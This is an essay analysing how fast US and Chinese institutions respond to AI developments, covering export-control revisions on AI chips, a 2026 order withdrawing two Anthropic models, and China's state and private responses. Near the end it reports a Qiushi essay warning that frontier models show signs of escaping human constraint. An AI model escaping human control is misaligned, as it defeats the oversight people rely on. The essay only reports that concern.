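American companies pay for most of the country's frontier AI, and they can expand a project without waiting for a new fiscal year. The Pentagon's budget calendar will therefore have little effect on how soon an American company matches a rival's gain in commercial models. The military can also buy access to a commercial model under an existing contract, and that purchase may not count as a new start.

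The budget calendar matters for things companies are unlikely to pay for themselves, such as autonomous weapons, secure computers for classified work and the testing of models on military tasks. It also affects civilian agencies such as CAISI, which is funded through the Commerce Department's budget. The same continuing resolution covers that budget, so even a modest increase for CAISI's testers may have to wait.

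In those areas, a long wait for money can also commit officials to the wrong purchase, because a system they specify around the AI models of January 2027 would be badly out of date by October 2028. Broad budget lines would let officials change the specification later, but also make it harder for Congress to see what it is buying.

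## How US export controls were revised before and after Huawei's 2023 chip

Export controls don't have to wait for Congress to appropriate money, so they can take effect much sooner than a new defence programme. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on AI chip sales to China that took effect the same day. But BIS raised concerns in October 2023 about Chinese companies renting American chips through the cloud, and its main rule against the practice came only in November 2026. Long delays usually come before a rule is published, while departments, companies and allies argue about whether to have one.

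### How BIS makes a rule

A revision usually starts with evidence that the existing controls have missed something. This evidence may come from an intelligence agency, licence applications or a private laboratory that takes a product apart. BIS staff then have to write a definition that covers the gap and that exporters can apply. For chips, this usually means a numerical limit, and companies can design products to fall just below it.

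Next, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which foreign companies to add to BIS's Entity List, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but Commerce drafts and publishes the rule. For controls on chip-making tools, the government may also negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that Chinese plants need.

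Most American agencies must publish a proposal, invite comments and wait before a regulation takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from these requirements, as the bureau explained in the January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS often issues "interim final rules", which can take effect before the public comments.

BIS may have to correct or explain a rule after publishing it. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of limits on AI exports issued that January. This left it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as BIS had required since November 2023. BIS confirmed that they did about a year later, on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

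BIS can also impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by writing to a single company. The requirement covers shipments of a particular product to a particular destination, and it binds as soon as the company receives the letter. Nvidia disclosed that it received one on 26 August 2022 covering its A100 and H100 chips, 42 days before BIS published rules covering those chips for all exporters. In October 2023 BIS published limits due to take effect a month later, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the limits on its most powerful chips applied immediately. Letters are fast partly because they don't need a definition that works for a whole industry. But they bind only the recipient, so a competitor can keep selling a similar chip until it gets a letter too.

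### A 7-nanometre chip thirteen months before the phone

The chip industry names its manufacturing generations in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a faster and more efficient chip. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, reported that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin-mining machines. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* recounts that TechInsights thought this low-volume product could be a step towards larger production.

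SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020, and BIS normally refused licences for anything "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. But SMIC reached 7 nanometres with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each chip several times. Manufacturers usually use these machines for chips of 14 to 28 nanometres, so it is hard to call them uniquely required for smaller ones.

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued much broader controls. They covered powerful AI chips, equipment for Chinese plants making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, and help from Americans to such plants. Biden's advisers had intended to compete with China over computing power since they arrived in 2021, so the rules were probably not a response to the TechInsights report, which had come out less than three months earlier. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, had also announced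 that instead of trying to keep China a certain distance behind, the United States would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023. Within days, TechInsights and Bloomberg took one apart and identified its processor, the Kirin 9000s, as a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. Huawei had lost TSMC, its Taiwanese supplier of such chips, in September 2020 and reportedly used up its stock two years later, so the phone surprised Washington. SMIC's ability to make a 7-nanometre chip had been public for more than a year, but the phone was new evidence that it could make enough of them for a flagship model.

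### Which rules answered the phone?

BIS issued its next package on 17 October 2023, 49 days after the phone went on sale. Much of the package was already in preparation before the sale, so the 49 days do not measure how long BIS took to respond. In July the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had urged restraint because of rumours of new controls, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023). BIS was also reportedly considering a rule on cloud computing that month.

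The main changes dealt with AI chips that American companies were selling to China, not with phone chips made there. Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the exchange rate of its A100 to 400 and sold the result to China as the A800. In 2023 BIS dropped the exchange-rate test and relied on a measure of computing power:

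total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An A100 or A800 can do about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. BIS set its upper limit for this figure at 4,800, just low enough to cover both chips. It also limited performance density, which is roughly computing power divided by chip area, so that buyers could not get the same power from many small chips.

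Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, so BIS took about eleven months to close that loophole. The new limits generally took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). Eleven or twelve months is a much better estimate of how long BIS took to respond than 49 days.

The package also tightened controls on chip-making equipment, which did affect what SMIC could do. The phone may have led officials to tighten those controls sooner or more strictly, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

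Letters to SMIC's suppliers were a clearer response to the phone. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had written to dozens of American suppliers in late 2023, halting shipments to SMIC's most advanced plant. The letters targeted the company and the production that the phone had drawn attention to, and they went out within about four months of its release.

On 2 December 2024, 461 days after the phone went on sale, BIS published another large package. It restricted 24 more types of chip-making tool and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and it added 140 companies to the Entity List. The controls on tools and factories were probably in part a late response to the phone, because they fit the problem it had exposed, while the memory controls concerned AI. BIS had been expected to update its rules at least once a year, so it would probably have issued a new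 package in 2024 even without the phone.

### A failure of controls, or proof that China was behind?

A group of House members led by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, saw the chip as a sign that somebody had violated US export controls. Their letter criticised BIS's ability to write and enforce the controls. They wanted a complete blockade of Huawei and SMIC and criminal charges against executives of both companies.

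Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said on 19 September 2023 that the government had "no evidence" that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. CSIS also thought the chip showed the limits of Chinese manufacturing. With SMIC's method, as few as 15% of the chips might work. TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in volume by 2019, which put SMIC four or five years behind, and TSMC and Samsung had since reached 3 nanometres.

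The two sides were partly judging the export controls against different aims. If the aim was to keep China several years behind, SMIC's position in 2023 showed that the controls had succeeded. But since September 2022 the US had aimed for the largest possible lead, and by that standard a Chinese phone with a 7-nanometre chip was at least a disappointment.

SMIC's lag also doesn't prove that the controls caused it, because SMIC trailed TSMC before they existed. The strongest case for an effect concerns extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most suitable tools for making chips at 7 nanometres and below. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and after American pressure in 2019 and 2020 it had no licence to sell them to China, so SMIC had to use the slower deep ultraviolet (DUV) method. That control predated the October 2022 rules and depended on the Dutch government.

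Raimondo's statement was accurate but not very reassuring, because she made it three weeks after the phone went on sale, too early to know how many chips SMIC could make. Chinese production later grew enough that *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes domestic AI chips as dominating the Chinese market, which suggests that forecasts of very limited output were too low.

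It was also too early to judge the October 2022 rules. They could not have stopped SMIC from making a chip it was already making in July 2022. Japan's matching controls on chip-making tools took effect on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the American rules. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September, 329 days after the American rules and three days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. SMIC therefore made the phone's first chips before the Dutch controls applied, and for most of the preceding year it could still buy tools from Japan. Washington had acted first and then spent months getting its allies to agree, which avoided delaying its own rules but gave Chinese companies time to stock up.

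### How long each control lasted

The intervals between the main revisions changed sharply in 2025. Each interval in the table starts with the announcement of a rule or, for the H20, with the government's letter to Nvidia.

| Date | Days since previous entry | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | – | Controls on AI chips and chip-making tools | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | 375 | New power limits, which catch the A800; more tools | Tighter |
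| 2 December 2024 | 412 | Memory, more tools, 140 companies | Tighter |
| 13 January 2025 | 42 | AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| 9 April 2025 | 86 | Letter restricting Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | 34 | BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| 14 July 2025 | 62 | Nvidia announces that H20 licences will follow | Looser |
| 30 September 2025 | 78 | Affiliates rule | Tighter |
| 10 November 2025 | 41 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser |
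| 15 January 2026 | 66 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | 305 | Controls on rented chips | Tighter |

The first three packages of export controls under Biden came a little more than a year apart. Seven changes followed in about a year. Three of them tightened controls, and the Trump administration reversed or suspended all three. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted 120 days, the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip 96 days, and the affiliates rule 41 days.

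Most exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had given them until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), but dropped the rule on 13 May. A long period for comments and compliance helps companies prepare, but here it also gave a new president time to cancel the rule.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 limits. It does about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368, just under the lower of BIS's two main limits, 2,400. But the H20 also had fast memory, which helps in running a trained AI model, and the 2023 limits did not measure memory speed. The April 2025 letter used memory speed instead.

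In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to an agreement with China on rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Officials were now using the control in trade negotiations as well as to respond to Chinese progress in AI.

The affiliates rule would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, making it harder to avoid the list by creating a new subsidiary. BIS suspended the rule in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce.

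### The H200 decision

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a 2023 chip one generation behind Nvidia's main line. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the approval, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of the revenue. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had restricted eight months earlier.

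The rule of 15 January 2026 kept the licence requirement but replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, and that shipments of each product to China would not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. How much the rule loosened the control depended on how officials judged the applications.

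BIS was quick to license chip sales to China. It approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to House records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, sometimes over other departments' objections, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

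Deliveries were much slower. The May records listed the approved chips as not shipped, and in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's government was limiting imports with its own licences. H200s piled up in Hong Kong, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling licensed chips of that family to China. Loosening the US control therefore had little effect on China's chip supply in the first year, mostly because of Beijing's decisions.

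The administration defends these sales by arguing that the H200 is no longer the best chip available and that the rule protects American supply. Kessler argued in January that controls should change as technology does, which is reasonable, since a limit fixed in 2022 would eventually cover chips of little military importance. But a government that adjusts its limits this way needs a way to judge which chips still matter, and the lobbying and the 25% payment make it hard to tell how much the administration weighed the H200's military importance in its decision.

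### Two models withdrawn in a day

In June 2026 the government acted quickly under the same export laws. The executive order of 2 June set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order amounted to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July, Lawfare reported in October 2026.

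Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order, though Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities". Its legal basis is doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law because it covered people merely using a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled goods. But the entry for model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had dropped a year earlier.

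The order took effect in a day because it went to one American company that was willing to obey. Commerce did not need to persuade an ally, define a class of products or worry that China would retaliate. The case therefore shows how fast the executive branch can act under favorable conditions, which is a poor guide to how soon it can limit a rival.

### Megaspeed and three years of rented chips

Under the October 2023 rules, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent one in a foreign data centre. CSIS had already found the Chinese AI company iFlyTek renting Nvidia A100s this way. BIS described the gap at the time but asked for comments instead of closing it. A year later, it made exports to foreign data centres easier by creating a way to approve some of them in advance, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

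On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a 132-page interim final rule on remote access, which requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need new licences, and that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them. The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) dates it to 19 November. BIS issued the rule 1,126 days after the request for comments.

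The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. As with the Huawei phone, the sequence of events is incomplete evidence of cause. BIS is unlikely to have written 132 pages in a few days, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

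The Megaspeed investigation is a clearer case of delay. Commerce began it in 2024, and its agents inspected the company with Singapore's police in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026), about 17 months after the inspection.

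Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all wanted to blacklist Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen". *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arguing with White House officials that tighter controls would worsen the trade war. Trump suggested Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

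Bessent had a reason to blame a colleague, and there was some case for caution. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation, and even in the November rule BIS cited a risk of diversion without finding that any had occurred. But the Entity List exists to deal with risks before a court has proved anything. Lutnick had also declined to add more than 100 other companies, including DeepSeek. Megaspeed and six related companies were the first additions since October 2025, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Weak evidence in each case can't easily explain a pause of more than a year affecting so many companies. The pause also largely coincides with the trade truce.

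BIS also has limited staff. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at the bureau had left thousands of licence applications waiting. A backlog may temporarily tighten controls, because a company can't export while its application is pending. But the same officials also write new rules and look for smuggled chips, so a complicated new rule such as the one on remote access makes more work for them as well as for exporters.

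### The position in early December 2026

The administration has been tightening controls on rented chips but still allows sales of some older chips. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that no further restrictions were needed on older Nvidia chips for China, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

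Congress wants stricter and more lasting limits. In November, members were pressing for at least four chip-export bills, including one that would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three such bills to the annual defence policy bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips in the class of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H200.

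BIS can already refuse licences for those chips, so the ban would mainly take the choice away from the president. That would make it much harder to trade the control away, as the administration did with the H20. But if Congress set the wrong limit, that would also be harder to correct. Nvidia has twice needed only small changes to get a chip under a limit that BIS had spent months preparing.

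## Whether China's state-directed system reacts faster

After the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, Beijing took 595 days to set up the largest of its national chip funds. That is nearly 20 months, about as long as a new Pentagon programme waits for its first money. China has a reputation for moving faster, and parts of its government do. Regulators issued binding rules for chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release. But private companies built most of the Chinese models that come closest to the American ones in capability.

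### How the whole-of-nation system works

The whole-of-nation system is China's practice of directing state, party, firms and research institutes at one technological goal. Chinese leaders often cite the programme that produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964 as its model. The Communist Party chooses the goals. In March 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the ministries, and had the Ministry of Science and Technology run the commission's office. Top leaders also send signals by what they study. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research academy, notes in the party journal *Qiushi* that Xi Jinping has twice led sessions on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior officials.

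Five-year plans turn the goals into tasks for ministries and provinces. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). State investment funds supply part of the money, usually by buying shares in companies. A new $138 billion national venture fund has robots and other physical uses of AI among its main targets.

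Local governments carry out much of China's AI policy. Officials who deliver growth and visible projects improve their chances of promotion, so when Beijing names a priority, cities compete to offer land, subsidies and cheap computing, as Hangzhou did for model developers. A response can therefore begin in dozens of places before Beijing has approved any projects.

How fast the system seems also depends on its goals. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. If that is right, Beijing may not see a stronger American model as a threat it has to match.

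### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

| Event abroad | Chinese response | Who acted | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 15 March 2016 | Three-year AI plan, 18 May 2016 | State | 64 |
| | National AI plan, 20 July 2017 | State | 492 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Baidu presents Ernie Bot, 16 March 2023 | Private firm | 106 |
| | Draft rules for generative AI, 11 April 2023 | State | 132 |
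| | Final rules, 13 July 2023 | State | 225 |
| | Ernie Bot opens to the general public, 31 August 2023 | Private firm, with state approval | 274 |
| US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Third national chip fund, 24 May 2024 | State | 595 |

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. About two months later, four Chinese agencies issued a three-year AI plan. They had probably started work on it before the match, because AI was already one of the fields in the government's "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015.

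AlphaGo then beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published its national AI plan less than two months later. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government is unlikely to write a plan of that size in eight weeks, so the 16 months since Lee's defeat are a better estimate of the response time. The White House had also published reports on AI in October 2016, and Chinese officials may have been responding to those as much as to AlphaGo. Private companies responded faster to Lee's defeat. Tencent's own Go program won an international computer tournament in March 2017, four months before the national plan appeared.

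The plan did not prevent the next surprise, which came when OpenAI, a private American company, released ChatGPT and found a mass audience for a large language model. The Chinese state had already backed very large language models by then. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the national and city governments support, had presented one with 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

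Baidu, the search company, presented Ernie Bot 106 days after ChatGPT's release. The demonstrations were prerecorded, and Baidu's shares fell during the event. In April 2023, the internet regulator published draft rules that would have made developers responsible for the truth of what their models generated. The final rules, published in July, softened this to a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. Three months from draft to final rules is fast for any large government. But the approval process kept Ernie Bot from the general public until the end of August, more than five months after Baidu presented it.

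Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. DeepSeek's V3, which Mok judged as good as GPT-4o, came out in December 2024, about 25 months after ChatGPT and seven months after GPT-4o. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had bought roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted them. DeepSeek had already caught up when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on government policy on 20 January 2025, the day the company released R1.

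### The response to the chip controls

China created its third chip fund 595 days after the American controls, but it invested state money in chips sooner through an existing fund. It had created the first such fund in 2014 and the second in 2019. The second invested about $1.9 billion in the memory-chip maker YMTC in early 2023, roughly five months after the controls. An existing fund can act quickly because it already has money and staff. The third fund took much longer to raise its 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors.

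Delivery has been even slower. Domestic companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of those, according to figures Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Some of the shift came from demand, because American rules had cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's best chips. Huawei also had a head start, because it had introduced its Ascend AI chips before the 2022 controls.

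Manufacturing remains the bottleneck. SMIC and its partners aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years, but they still depend on older machines and the wasteful multiple-exposure method. SMIC is testing the first Chinese immersion lithography machine, a kind of tool it now imports. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the more advanced EUV machine. Chan expects commercial use to be still years away. The Dutch government let ASML's licence to export an EUV machine to China lapse in 2019, so China had clear warning about six years before Reuters reported the prototype.

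Private developers found a partial answer to the chip shortage sooner, and it needed no new factories. They used designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and they stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek released V2, which relied heavily on the first method, in May 2024, about two weeks before the state set up its third fund. American and other laboratories were also working on these methods, but the shortage gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to prioritize them.

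### What speeds the system up and what slows it down

The best argument that China's system reacts faster is that few people can stop a decision once the leaders have made it. No opposition party can block the budget, and a court is unlikely to suspend a new rule. The party can also keep to a goal for decades. The 2014 chip plan ran to 2030, so officials already had institutions and companies to work through when the United States tightened its export controls.

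The Chinese state can choose where money goes, but this is weaker evidence of a faster reaction than it appears, because American companies planned to spend more without state direction. At a briefing on 31 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, cited an estimate that the country's computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan (about $550 billion) of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

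Because few people can block a decision, bad ones also pass quickly. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Over the next year they imposed penalties and new rules on internet companies, including a fine of about $2.8 billion for Alibaba. The campaign was still affecting investors when ChatGPT appeared. It may have made large companies more cautious about ambitious projects, though nobody can show that Alibaba or Baidu would otherwise have built ChatGPT first.

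Competition between cities produces duplicate projects. A chip company in Wuhan, HSMC, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan with local government support and collapsed without making a commercial chip. After ChatGPT, local governments and investors announced more than 500 data-centre projects in two years. MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news outlets, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. Many of the centres were in the wrong places or had equipment that did not suit customers' needs. Demand has grown since then, so that figure is probably out of date, but in July 2026 the planning agency's spokesman still warned against everyone rushing to build computing networks at once. In November another official told local governments to choose industries "scientifically and rationally" and to treat the country as one chessboard, according to China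 National Radio.

Local officials have reason to hide bad news, because their superiors decide their promotions. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new disease. The government confirmed on 20 January that the disease spread between people, and three days later it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. The government acted very fast once it began to respond, but officials had already wasted some of the weeks in which a smaller response might have worked.

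China's leaders depend more on subordinates for news about the country's own chip yields or empty data centres than for news that an American company has released a better model, which they can learn without a local official. A leader who hears only good reports about domestic chips may cut off imports too early. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei chips and the training failed. Beijing nevertheless limited imports of Nvidia's H200 in 2026. The limits may make China safer from future American controls, but for now they slow the companies competing with American laboratories.

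### Longer stillness and larger jumps

Researchers can use budgets to compare political systems without relying on a few well-known episodes. In *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) tested two opposing predictions. If having fewer institutional obstacles matters most, authoritarian governments should adjust spending smoothly as problems arise. But these governments lack a free press and competitive elections to alert them to problems, so if information matters most, they should ignore problems for longer and then make larger changes.

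The researchers compared periods of greater and lesser freedom within each of four countries. For three of them, they used ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation. They calculated how much each budget category changed each year relative to total spending, then used L-kurtosis to measure the shape of the distribution of these changes. A few extreme values affect L-kurtosis less than ordinary kurtosis, and a normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

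| Country | Less free period | L-kurtosis | Freer period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–06 and 2010–14 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–72 and 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–78 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–85 and 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–10 | 0.321 |
| Malta | British rule, 1827–1921 | 0.652 | Self-government, 1922–36 | 0.569 |

All four pairs show the same pattern, and Malta's figure fell again, to 0.483, in 2001–11, long after independence. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that democracies gain more from better information than authoritarian governments gain from facing fewer obstacles. They also discuss two studies closer to the Chinese case. In Hong Kong, W. F. Lam and K. N. Chan found that officials whom voters could not remove put off change until the pressure became dangerous and then responded forcefully. K. N. Chan and S. Zhao found that budgets changed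 less abruptly in Chinese regions with more labour disputes, which suggests that officials pay closer attention when they feel threatened.

I would put little weight on the size of these differences, which the researchers call "only modest". Free Turkey had a jumpier budget than unfree Russia, so something other than political freedom matters more. Brazil's "less free" years include 1995 to 2001, when it had elected presidents and was not a dictatorship. Brazil's result also reverses when measured by ordinary kurtosis, which is 87 for the less free period and 231 for the freer one. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes*, which covers 73 years of Hungarian policy, also finds long stability and occasional large jumps under socialism, but describes the pattern as similar to that in developed democracies.

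Like ordinary kurtosis, L-kurtosis doesn't measure how long a government waited, so any conclusion about response time depends on the theory that pressure builds until a government acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's progress adds one unit of pressure a month. A democracy decides to act at 12 units and takes another 12 months to deliver, for a total of 24 months. An authoritarian government waits for 18 units but delivers in three months, so it finishes in 21. If it had waited for 24 units, it would have finished in 27 months, later than the democracy, because it would have decided 12 months later and saved only nine months on delivery.

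China probably waits less time before acting on AI than these studies suggest, because American progress is public and Xi has made AI a priority. The larger jumps in its response are easier to see, as in the rush to build data centres after ChatGPT.

### The reaction to American models in 2026

China has a harder time assessing closed American models than the United States has assessing Chinese models. CAISI can download a Chinese model's weights, but Chinese officials can't do that with Anthropic's Mythos. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in China of a model the country cannot use. Chinese testers would have to rely on Anthropic's results, reports from other users or espionage.

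The first reported responses came from Chinese security firms and state-run universities, which in late June 2026 were training specialists and building systems of AI agents to defend against AI-driven attacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). By 7 July officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's own advanced models, according to Zafar's *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). These reactions were quick, but the available accounts give little detail and don't show whether any network became safer.

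Private firms also provided most of the response in models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro in August, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the same month. All three companies had certainly begun work on these models before the summer. A Chinese commentary by Zhou Li (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws, but a single test is weak evidence that it had caught up in hacking. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributed much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. The state helps with the infrastructure. TMTPost reported that the NDRC's spokesman praised DeepSeek and Moonshot by name at the July briefing, but he was describing what they had already released.

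At the same briefing he promised to speed up work on a national AI law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another NDRC official, made much the same promise for the period to 2030. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the government would also set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and support "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try new products under supervision. Developers would have to disclose security risks, incidents and flaws, but would get transition periods, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

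Caixin noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI law. The State Council had first put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, more than three years earlier. The chatbot rules took less than eight months because one regulator led the work and the subject was narrow. A general law has to settle what many ministries and industries may do, and they disagree even under one-party rule. In the meantime, China relies on narrower rules and standards. It had nearly 200 key AI standards by August (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

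On 16 November *Qiushi* published an essay on the slow pace of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that an "intelligence explosion" might produce goals that threaten human survival. The essay said that talks on a single international standard often take years and that governments tend to act only after a risk has spread widely. As an example, it said conflicting national rules on disclosure had delayed repairs to flaws in widely used open models in dozens of countries in 2026. Its proposals included using AI to find risks sooner and starting international cooperation on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief.

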